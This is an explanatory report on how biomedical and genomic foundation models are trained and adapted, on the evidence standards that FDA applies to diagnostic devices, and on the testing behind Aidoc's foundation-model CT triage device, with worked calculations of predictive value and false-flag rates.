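# Biomedical and Genomic Foundation Models in Patient Care: Validation, Assurance and Regulation

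## What are biomedical and genomic foundation models?

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, usually without task labels, and then adapted to many tasks. Biomedical versions learn from medical images such as CT scans, microscope slides and photographs of the retina, while genomic versions learn from DNA or protein sequences. According to *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University research centre coined the term "foundation model" in August 2021.

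*nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) counts over 1,400 approved medical AI algorithms, more than three-quarters of them for radiology. Developers typically trained each one from scratch for a single task, using images that experts had labelled. Labelling is the expensive part, because a specialist has to look at every image and record a diagnosis or draw round a tumour. A foundation model instead does most of its learning before it is given any labels, so developers can use fewer labelled images for each later task.

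People use the term "foundation model" loosely. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and found training sets ranging from under 100,000 images to several million. About half of the studies covered a single part of the body. Readers who see "foundation model" in a product description can therefore infer little about how much data the model was trained on or how varied that data was.

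### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first, general stage of training. It sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (often hundreds of millions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

RETFound, a model for eye images, is a good worked example because its developers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital described the recipe in full. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, collected 904,170 colour photographs of the retina and 736,442 cross-sectional scans, and built a separate model for each type. For the photographs, training went like this:

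1. Software resizes each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches.
2. It hides 75% of the patches at random, which leaves 49 visible.
3. A large network, the encoder, converts each visible patch into a list of 1,024 numbers, its "features".
4. A smaller network, the decoder, uses those features to fill in the missing patches.
5. The training program compares the guess with the real image and nudges all the weights to shrink the error.

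Training repeated this cycle over the whole collection 800 times, which took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. It used no diagnoses. But to fill in a missing stretch of blood vessel, the model needs an encoder that captures information about how vessels run, and the trained model could redraw the optic nerve and large vessels from a quarter of the picture. The developers then discarded the decoder and kept the encoder, which others reuse.

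A second training method matches scans to the reports that radiologists wrote about them. One network encodes the scan, another encodes the text, and training makes the features of true pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. *TotalFM* (2026), a Japanese CT model, uses both methods, with about 280,000 CT series for hiding and filling in and about 140,000 series with reports for matching.

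Genomic pretraining works on the same principle, with DNA letters instead of patches. Evo 2, a DNA model, takes a stretch of sequence and assigns a probability to each of A, C, G and T being the next letter. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the letter that actually follows, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 3. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports training on 9 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life, and the model can take in up to a million letters at once.

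Other models hide letters in the middle of a sequence and predict them from both sides. ESM-1b, an early protein model, did this with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, across 250 million protein sequences. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* gives the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{M} \sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{/M})$$

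Here $x$ is a protein sequence, $M$ is the set of hidden positions, and $x_{/M}$ is the sequence with those positions blanked out. The formula adds up the same penalty as before over the hidden positions and averages the total over sequences. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a letter that the model rates very unlikely at some position may be damaging. Researchers can therefore use a model trained without any diagnoses to score a patient's variant.

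### Some current models

In radiology, Harsy and colleagues trained nnFoundation, a pair of models, on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 sources. Curia, also for CT and MRI, has 86 million parameters and was trained on 150,000 examinations, according to *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (2026). Pathology models are often bigger. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, lists Atlas, which has 632 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million slides, and Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million slides from 225,000 patients. RETFound has roughly 300 million parameters, according to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*.

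Genomic models vary far more in size. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters (Consens, Li and colleagues, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, 2025), while GPN-Star has 200 million. GPN-Star predicts hidden DNA letters with the help of aligned genomes from related species. Ye, Benegas and colleagues found that it beat Evo 2 at identifying disease-causing human variants (*Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, 2026). Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome fits the definition of a foundation model less well, because Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues trained it on laboratory measurements of gene activity, which are labels of a sort (*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, 2026). It is included here because one model predicts thousands of different measurements and other researchers can adapt it further.

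Larger, more broadly trained models are not always better tools. Harsy and colleagues tested how well foundation models outline organs and lesions on 3D scans, compared with nnU-Net, a method that trains a new network for each dataset. None of the earlier foundation models outperformed nnU-Net, but the team's own convolutional model did, by 1.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap.

### Adapting a pretrained model

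The upstream developer is the company or research group that pretrained the model. Others can build on that model in a few ways, which differ in how much of the original they keep.

| Way of reuse | What training changes | What stays as the upstream developer left it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | A small new classifier | Every weight in the encoder |
| Fine-tuning with small add-ons | The added modules and a new output layer | The original weights, though the features coming out differ |
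| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, plus a new output layer | The network's design |
| Prompting | Nothing | The whole model |

With frozen features, the encoder stays unchanged. It converts each image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learns from labelled cases which numbers go with disease. *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines* (2026) reports a very small example in which a classifier on frozen RETFound features got 38 of 45 retinal photographs right.

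Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. It takes much less compute than pretraining: Zhou and colleagues needed about 70 minutes on one modest graphics processor for every 1,000 images. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, while variants that need less compute keep the original weights fixed and train small modules inserted into the model.

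Prompting means giving a model an instruction such as "find tumours in this MRI", perhaps with a few worked examples. The model must accept text, so an image-only encoder like RETFound cannot take a prompt. DNA models allow something similar, because a user can enter a sequence and read off the probabilities without training anything.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 705 studies and finds no consistent ranking among frozen use, partial updating and full fine-tuning. The choice also affects assurance in ways that accuracy figures don't show. A company that keeps the encoder frozen can check its copy against the published file, and what other groups have learned about that encoder's features still applies. Full fine-tuning produces new weights that possibly only the company has tested.

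### Scores, flags and free text

An adapted RETFound outputs a probability for each disease category on a fixed list, and the highest is taken as the answer. AlphaGenome's output also has a fixed format but is much longer, with thousands of numerical tracks along the DNA. Other products generate text. PathChat, a pathology model, combines an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about a slide, and several CT models draft radiology reports.

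The same encoder can be used in a product that flags disease or one that writes reports, and the results may differ. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that earlier CT models did worse at report writing than the same encoder did when trained to detect one specific disease. Scoring also differs, because a flag can be marked right or wrong against the true answers, while a report may name the right tumour on the wrong side or leave out a second one, and someone has to decide how to score such errors.

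### From upstream developer to hospital

A medical device is, roughly, a product, including software, that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or monitoring disease. Its intended use, meaning the medical purpose, users and patients that the maker states, determines how the law regulates it. An encoder that a university posts for research comes with no such statement and is ordinarily not a device, but it becomes part of one when it is built into a product sold to detect eye disease. The first imaging devices built on foundation models already have US clearance.

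Suppose a company builds a screening product on RETFound. Its intended use might be to flag diabetic retinopathy (a form of eye damage caused by diabetes) in adults with diabetes, using photographs that trained staff take in general practice.

The upstream developer knows the pretraining data but cannot know who will use the encoder, or for what. Zhou and colleagues know that about 90% of the photographs used to train RETFound came from patients with diabetes at one London eye hospital, and which cameras took them. They released the weights publicly, but the hospital images contain sensitive patient data and are available only by application. RETFound itself started from an upstream model that had already learned from 1.4 million everyday photographs.

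The company is the device maker and is legally responsible for the finished device. It knows its own labelled images, its fine-tuning, its test results and the score at which the product raises a flag, but it knows only what the upstream developer published about the pretraining data. For example, 88,702 of the photographs used to pretrain RETFound came from EyePACS, a public collection. A maker that chose EyePACS as its "unseen" test set would be testing on images that had already shaped the encoder. The maker also needs to check the original paper, because second-hand accounts can differ from it. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* describes the training images as coming mostly from participants in UK Biobank, a large volunteer health study. Zhou and colleagues list no UK Biobank images in the pretraining data and used that cohort for testing.

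The hospital knows its patients, its cameras and how common the disease is locally, and it can find out later who actually had the disease. It may know only what the instructions for use disclose about the model, and these need not name the encoder. Local conditions can decide whether the product works. When Zhou and colleagues moved their stroke predictor from Moorfields patients to UK Biobank, where ages, ethnic mix and cameras differed, its accuracy fell steeply. A fault in the encoder may also carry over into the product, and the hospital is badly placed to trace it.

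Upstream developers vary a lot in how much they release. The Evo 2 developers released weights, code and training data. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* lists sixteen slide-reading encoders, most with public weights but only five with fully public training data. In genomics, a laboratory may also depend on another company to host the model. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a researcher scored 565 variants in one gene, ACVRL1, by sending sequences to a copy of Evo 2 that the chip company NVIDIA runs on its own servers. A laboratory that works this way never holds the model and has to trust the host to say when the version changes.

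### Measuring accuracy

To test the invented product, the maker compares its answers with a reference standard, which is the best available guide to the true answer, such as expert consensus or biopsy. The quality of reference standards varies more than accuracy figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues used one retinopathy dataset with grades agreed by a panel of three retina specialists, and another that may have relied on a single clinician.

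Say the maker tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease according to the reference standard. All the counts here are made up.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags (here 90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag (810 of 900, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition (90 of 180, or 50%).

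The positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In a clinic where 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same device flags 9 of them, along with 99 of the 990 healthy people. Its positive predictive value drops to 9 in 108, or about 8%.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a patient is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in many papers) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

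Research papers rely heavily on AUC, which leaves out much of what a clinic needs to know. For heart attacks within three years, RETFound reached an AUC of 0.737 in internal testing, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 67%. If 5% of patients had a heart attack in that period (a hypothetical rate), about one in ten flags would be correct. Small test sets also make the AUC itself imprecise. In the ACVRL1 study, Evo 2 had an AUC of 0.797 (95% confidence interval 0.656 to 0.921), but only 13 of the 309 variants tested were in the harmless group.

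## What evidence do conventional diagnostic tools need?

The evidence behind conventional diagnostic tools varies widely. One stool test for bowel cancer reached the US market after a study of more than 10,000 people, while many AI imaging products reached it after tests on a few hundred stored cases. A foundation-model product can therefore look well or poorly tested, depending on which conventional tool it is compared with.

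### Measuring correctly, tracking disease, helping patients

Analytical validity is whether a test measures correctly. Clinical validity is whether its result tracks disease. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value are all measures of clinical validity. Clinical utility is whether using the test helps patients, for example by preventing deaths or saving sight.

A tool can do well on one of these and badly on the next. Cologuard, a stool test for blood and for altered DNA shed by bowel tumours, measures its targets well. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2014), which explains why the agency approved the test, describes laboratory work showing that it could detect altered DNA at a level of 1%. But when the maker tried Cologuard on people due for screening, the test flagged only 42% of those with advanced adenomas, which are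 growths that may turn into cancer. Smaller growths tend to shed less DNA, and even a test that measures DNA well can miss a growth if the altered DNA never reaches the stool.

Clinical validity doesn't guarantee utility either. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, noted that plenty of evidence supported early detection of diabetic eye disease, but not of glaucoma. So a program could detect glaucoma in retinal photographs very accurately while doctors remained unsure whether screening with it helps patients. An accurate test can also fail to help when patients don't get follow-up care. If a practice correctly flags 100 people but only 20 reach an eye clinic, the other 80 don't benefit.

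For imaging software, analytical validity mostly means getting the same measurement from a repeat scan or a different scanner. Products already on sale can fall short of this. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, reports some evidence that measurements stay consistent across different scan settings. The evidence on agreement between products is less favourable, so a patient's result may partly depend on which product the hospital bought.

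### The US routes to market

FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines what a maker has to submit (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The counts in this table come from *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026), which analysed all 1,614 entries on FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026.

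| Route | Who uses it | What the maker must show | AI entries | Of which radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Makers of mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device | 1,553 | 1,212 |
| De Novo | Makers of new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | That the device is safe and effective in its own right | 40 | 9 |
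| Premarket approval | Makers of high-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 | 9 |

An entry is one authorisation, so a product with several versions appears several times. Alshahrani puts the number of distinct devices at 1,195.

A 510(k) submission compares a new device with an earlier one, called the "predicate". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ, but the differences must not raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions, and the maker must show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

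This comparison between two products doesn't show whether either of them helps patients. Suppose a maker cleared a lung-nodule detector ten years ago based on its accuracy on stored scans. A competitor can get clearance by matching that accuracy, and a third company can then match the competitor. None of these companies has to find out whether patients with lung cancer live longer. Such chains are common. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 opened a product category in which other devices later got 510(k) clearance, with 181 such clearances in all. Alshahrani also cites earlier work that traced the predicates of many AI devices back to products containing no AI.

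A 510(k) submission can still contain a lot of testing, and what FDA expects depends on what the software is for. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* distinguishes two common designs. In standalone testing, the maker runs the software alone on stored cases and scores its answers. In a reader study, the maker tests doctors and software together, typically by having radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. RAPS's regulatory handbook, *From X-Rays to AI*, advises makers of software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease to do both. For triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, the consultancy Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* lists standalone accuracy and the time the software takes to raise an alert.

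A reader study gives better evidence of how a tool will perform in clinical use than a standalone test does, because a radiologist may ignore a correct flag or accept a wrong one. But the radiologists know they are in a study and that their answers won't affect anyone's treatment, so they may read differently than they would in practice.

### Cologuard

Cologuard went through premarket approval, the most demanding route. It combines several DNA markers and a measurement of blood in the stool into a score from 0 to 1,000, and a score of 183 or more counts as positive. The maker, Exact Sciences, set that cut-off using 953 stool samples from people whose colonoscopy results it already knew. On those samples plus 50 others, the test caught about 98% of cancers. That figure was bound to overstate the test's accuracy, because the maker had tuned the score on nearly all the same samples.

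The company also had two or more operators at each of three laboratories run the same kinds of sample, to measure how much results varied between operators and between laboratories. It tested 151 specimens from people with other cancers and inflammatory diseases to see whether these conditions caused positive results, and estimated that they would add about two positives per 10,000 people screened.

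The main study, DeeP-C, enrolled 12,776 people aged 50 to 84 at average risk of bowel cancer, from 90 sites in the United States and Canada. Each person sent in a stool sample and then had a colonoscopy, whatever the stool test showed. If only people with positive stool tests had been given a colonoscopy, the study could not have measured how many cancers the test missed. The laboratory staff did not know the colonoscopy results.

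The company analysed 10,023 people, of whom 65 had cancer. It compared Cologuard with FIT, an established stool test that looks only for blood.

| | Cologuard | FIT |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 60 of 65 (92.3%) | 48 of 65 (73.8%) |
| Advanced adenomas flagged | 42.4% | 23.8% |
| People with neither, left unflagged | 86.6% | 94.9% |

Cologuard found more cancers than FIT but gave many more false positives. Of the 1,613 people with a positive Cologuard result, 60 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 3.7%. Another 322 had an advanced adenoma, and the remaining 1,231 had neither. FDA estimated that for every 100,000 people screened, Cologuard would find 129 more cancers than FIT, give about 9,000 more people without cancer a positive result, and lead to about 61 more injuries or complications from follow-up colonoscopies. FDA's advisers voted 10 to 0 that the benefits outweighed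 the risks.

Even a study this large had few cancer cases in some groups. Cologuard detected 53 of 55 cancers in white participants but only 5 of 8 in Black participants. With eight cases, the gap could easily be due to chance, and FDA found no statistically significant difference by race.

The study also measured only accuracy. Exact Sciences agreed to follow 1,830 people for three years after approval, mainly to check predictive values, but nobody had to show that the test reduced deaths from bowel cancer. The case for utility was indirect, based on the test's ability to find cancers and on other reasons doctors had to think that finding them early is worthwhile.

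Exact Sciences ran another large study for Cologuard Plus, the successor to Cologuard. HCPLive's *FDA Approves Exact Sciences’ Cologuard Plus Test for Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports 95% sensitivity for cancer and 94% specificity in nearly 19,000 participants. Makers of imaging software rarely run a comparable study for a first version, let alone an update.

### IDx-DR

IDx-DR is a single-task AI device that examines retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a clinician reviewing them. The FDA authorised it in 2018 through the De Novo route as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It is now called LumineticsCore and is one of three such systems with US clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

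Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial. Ordinary clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs that the software analysed. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes along with cross-sectional scans, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The reference grades were therefore based on more detailed images than the software received.

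Among the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% for more-than-mild disease and a specificity of 90.7%. The targets, which the team had discussed with FDA in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been below the target. Cologuard's threshold was lower, at 65%, but its statistical rule was stricter because the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed that threshold.

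Forty people had no grade from the reading centre. When the researchers assumed that the software had got all of them wrong, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a collection of stored images, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to the tougher reference standard, lower-quality photographs taken by ordinary staff, and a less selected group of patients. This comparison is the most useful one for judging other AI products, because software evaluated only on stored images has not been tested under most of these conditions, and there is no reliable way to predict how far its figures would fall.

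The trial did not track participants' eyesight. As with Cologuard, the argument for utility relied on what doctors already knew about early treatment and on the lack of a good alternative, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes were having eye examinations as often as recommended.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial came closer to testing clinical utility, because researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and followed their outcomes. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the group without AI, enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022.

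Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Their main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. This is a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because a programme can find more cancers by detecting slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

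*AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it showed this. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) goes further and states that AI reduced these later diagnoses by 12%. The rates do differ by 12%, but they correspond to only about 82 women with AI and 93 without. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to about 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction.

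The other results are stronger. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than in the control group, where it was 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, epocrates reports. Earlier analyses of the same trial found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and gave radiologists 44% less reading work. The reduced workload benefits a health service short of radiologists, even if no patient's outcome changes.

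MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years. Its results may not apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Still, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

### What reviewers found about AI devices on the market

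Several research groups have reviewed FDA's public files to see what testing the typical AI device had. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices listed by August 2024. The files reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there was none for 218, and were unclear for 180. Of the 505, 193 had retrospective studies, which use data already collected, 41 had a prospective study without randomisation, and 12 had a randomised study. The files didn't give the study design for the rest.

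*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a 2025 review, covered 717 radiology devices. Makers had tested 33 (5%) prospectively and 56 (8%) with a human in the loop. The second figure is roughly the share with something like a reader study. Tests of AI devices are also often small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices, and the median sample size was 300 among the 323 that reported one.

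In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. They describe these trials as prospective, although their table classes four as retrospective. Three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. In radiology, they linked just 3 of 1,059 devices to any registered trial.

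That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 33 prospectively tested radiology devices in the other review. The search method probably explains the difference. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trial registrations through links in FDA summaries, so they would not have counted a study that a manufacturer ran but never registered. They could also have missed a trial like MASAI, which academic researchers ran. The "3 devices" in their title is probably a minimum.

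Carey, in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, reports a broader objection to all these counts. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, argue that reviewers often confuse how well a maker tested a device with how much of the testing FDA published. In their experience, FDA expects test data from several hospitals that weren't involved in training the model, and from patients who resemble the intended population, even where the public summary mentions none of this. Both have helped develop FDA-cleared devices, so they know the process firsthand but aren't neutral about it.

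Diab and Lotter are probably right that decent studies exist for some of the blank entries, but hospitals can't use undisclosed studies to choose a product. It seems much less likely that makers are hiding many prospective trials, which are expensive and good for sales. Diab and Lotter also say that makers of software meant to assist radiologists rely largely on retrospective testing.

Results for specific patient groups are even scarcer. Windecker and colleagues found results or data broken down by sex for 145 of the 505 devices with a clinical study, and by age for 117. Journal articles supply only some of the missing results. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 published studies of 252 radiology products on the market. Only 77 of the studies gave both the number of patients and the product's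 performance by sex, age or ethnicity, and only 8 did so for ethnicity. Recent studies were no better at reporting these figures than older ones.

Walston and colleagues also worked out how much an overall figure can conceal. If a product's overall sensitivity is $S$ and a group makes up a share $x$ of the diseased patients, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

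A product's overall sensitivity can hide much lower sensitivity in one group. Suppose 100 people have the disease, 47 of them women, and the product misses 16. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but if all 16 are women, it has caught only 31 of the 47, or 66%. If a group makes up 14% of patients, the same product could miss every case in that group. Real products are unlikely to fail this unevenly, but a buyer with only the overall figure can't rule it out.

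### Where most radiology software falls

The conventional standard therefore varies widely. The most demanding evidence comes from large prospective studies like Cologuard's and, for a few products, randomised trials like MASAI. Most radiology software is supported by much less demanding evidence. FDA cleared 98.5% of the radiology entries on its list through 510(k), typically with a retrospective test of accuracy on stored scans and sometimes a reader study. These studies provide evidence of clinical validity under favourable conditions, but very little evidence about utility.

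The lower bar for assistive software is partly justified because a radiologist still looks at the scan and can overrule the software, whereas nobody checked IDx-DR's answer before the patient heard it. For this reason, Diab and Lotter accept retrospective testing for assistive products but want prospective studies for any that interpret scans on their own. The argument is weaker when busy radiologists come to rely on the software, and only a study of radiologists using it can show how often that happens.

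A maker may be right that its foundation-model device meets the same standard as existing radiology software, but that standard requires much less evidence than Exact Sciences had to provide for a stool test.

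## What evidence has cleared imaging devices built on foundation models?

The most detailed public file on a foundation-model imaging device is for BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body, from the Israeli company Aidoc. FDA cleared the device through the 510(k) route on 7 January 2026 and published the clearance letter with Aidoc's summary of its testing (FDA, 2026). Aidoc sells several products called BriefCase-Triage, so this section uses the file number, K252970, to identify this one.

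### What Aidoc's device does

The software cleared under K252970 checks adult CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis for 11 urgent findings, including appendicitis and pelvic fracture. When it detects a possible finding, it sends an alert with a small, low-quality preview image so that a specialist can open the scan sooner. It does not mark the scan, and a radiologist still reads every scan in full. The software is meant to change when the radiologist looks at a scan, and an incorrect result should not directly change the diagnosis.

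Aidoc is both the upstream developer of the foundation model and the maker of the device. In its summary, Aidoc describes "modules fine tuned from a locked foundation model". A locked model's weights don't change while hospitals are using it. The summary doesn't make clear whether Aidoc also kept the encoder's weights frozen while training the modules.

The predicate was an earlier Aidoc product, K251406, which looks only for aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery). According to the K252970 summary, Aidoc fine-tuned that product from a foundation model too. Aidoc therefore didn't have to argue that the newer device was equivalent to conventional software.

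### How Aidoc tested it

Aidoc ran the software by itself on stored scans from six US sites and compared its answers with those of three senior radiologists. For each of the 11 findings, it used 280 scans, about half of which showed the finding. Without overlap, that would be 3,080 scans, but Aidoc used only 1,769, so many must have counted towards more than one finding. For example, a scan showing appendicitis can also serve as a scan without a pelvic fracture.

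Aidoc set its targets in advance: an AUC above 0.95 for each finding, and sensitivity and specificity above 80%.

| Finding | Scans with it (of 280) | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 146 | 0.999 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 139 | 0.992 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 141 | 0.995 | 97.9% | 97.8% |
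| Bowel with poor blood supply, or gas in its wall | 146 | 0.988 | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Kidney stone causing a blockage | 150 | 0.986 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 154 | 0.974 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 145 | 0.996 | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Spleen injury | 140 | 1.000 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 140 | 0.999 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 140 | 0.998 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
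| Pelvic fracture | 143 | 0.989 | 96.5% | 96.4% |

The device met every target comfortably. Even the lowest AUC, for small bowel obstruction, had a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 0.952. The intervals for sensitivity and specificity are wider because each was estimated from only about 140 scans. For abscess, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 90% to 98%.

These figures measure agreement with radiologists' readings of the scans. Surgeons could have confirmed many of the appendicitis cases, but the summary mentions no such check, so the study would not have exposed an error that the software and all three radiologists made.

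The test scans were also "distinct in time or center" from the training scans, so a test scan could come from a hospital that had supplied training scans, as long as it came from a different period. Such a hospital probably still had many of the same scanners and a similar mix of patients. The study therefore can't show how well the software works at hospitals that supplied no training scans, which make up most of its customers. It is unclear whether "training" here includes the foundation model's pretraining or only the fine-tuning.

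Aidoc also measured how long the software took to send an alert. It averaged 45 seconds, against 10.7 seconds for the predicate. Aidoc calls the two comparable, which is fair if the aim is to save minutes. But FDA's rules for triage software, which Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* reproduces in full, require evidence of "effective triage", such as faster review by clinicians. Aidoc's summary has no data on whether anyone opened a scan sooner because of the alerts.

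### What the figures mean for ordinary scans

About half the scans in each test set showed the finding. In a hospital, far fewer would, so the positive predictive value would be lower. If $p$ is the share of scans with the disease, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The calculation assumes that 1% of a hospital's scans show an abscess, a figure chosen for illustration. It also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the test.

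| | Aidoc's test set | 10,000 hospital scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with an abscess | 139 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 132 | 95 |
| Scans without an abscess | 141 | 9,900 |
| Of these, flagged | 6 | 426 |
| Positive predictive value | 96% | 18% |

So a flag that was right 96% of the time in the test would be right about 18% of the time in this hospital. The 18% figure is very uncertain because the specificity estimate is based on six false flags in 141 scans. The confidence interval for specificity runs from 91% to 98.4%, which would give a positive predictive value in this hospital of about 10% to 37%.

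Hospitals have some control over how often the flags are correct. Aidoc tested four other cut-offs for each finding, and one of those for abscess has a specificity of 98.6% and a sensitivity of 94.2%. At 1% prevalence, about 40% of the flags at that cut-off would be correct.

A device with 11 findings also has 11 chances to raise a false flag on the same scan. If the errors are independent, the chance that a scan with none of the 11 findings gets no flags is the product of the 11 specificities:

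$$0.985 \times 0.957 \times 0.978 \times \cdots \times 0.964 \approx 0.76$$

About 24% of such scans would therefore carry at least one false flag. This assumes the software checks for all 11 findings on every scan, hospitals use the default cut-offs, and the specificities measured in the test hold for ordinary scans.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the modules come from one foundation model, and a blurred scan or unusual anatomy might set off several of them at once. False flags would then cluster, and fewer than 24% of clear scans would have at least one. Without assuming independence, the share could range from 4.3% (if all other false flags fell on scans that already had a false abscess flag) to 27% (if no two fell on the same scan). The average is about 27 false flags per 100 clear scans in every case.

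The choice of cut-off matters even more here than for a single finding. If every finding uses its most specific setting, the same multiplication gives false flags on 3% to 4% of clear scans, with sensitivities from 88% to 97%. With the settings at the sensitive end of Aidoc's range, 56% of clear scans would be falsely flagged.

False flags do less harm in triage than in diagnosis, because they mostly just make the queue less useful. If 100 scans, 10 of them urgent, are waiting in random order, an urgent scan is on average about 50th in line. If the software flags all 10 urgent scans and also 22 of the other 90 (24%), and the radiologist reads flagged scans first, an urgent scan is on average about 16th. But the 68 unflagged scans move back from an average of about 50th to about 66th. Aidoc states that its software doesn't lower the priority of any scan, which is true of the software's output,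 but a radiologist who opens one scan sooner has to open another one later. Any patient whose urgent finding the software missed would be among those waiting longer.

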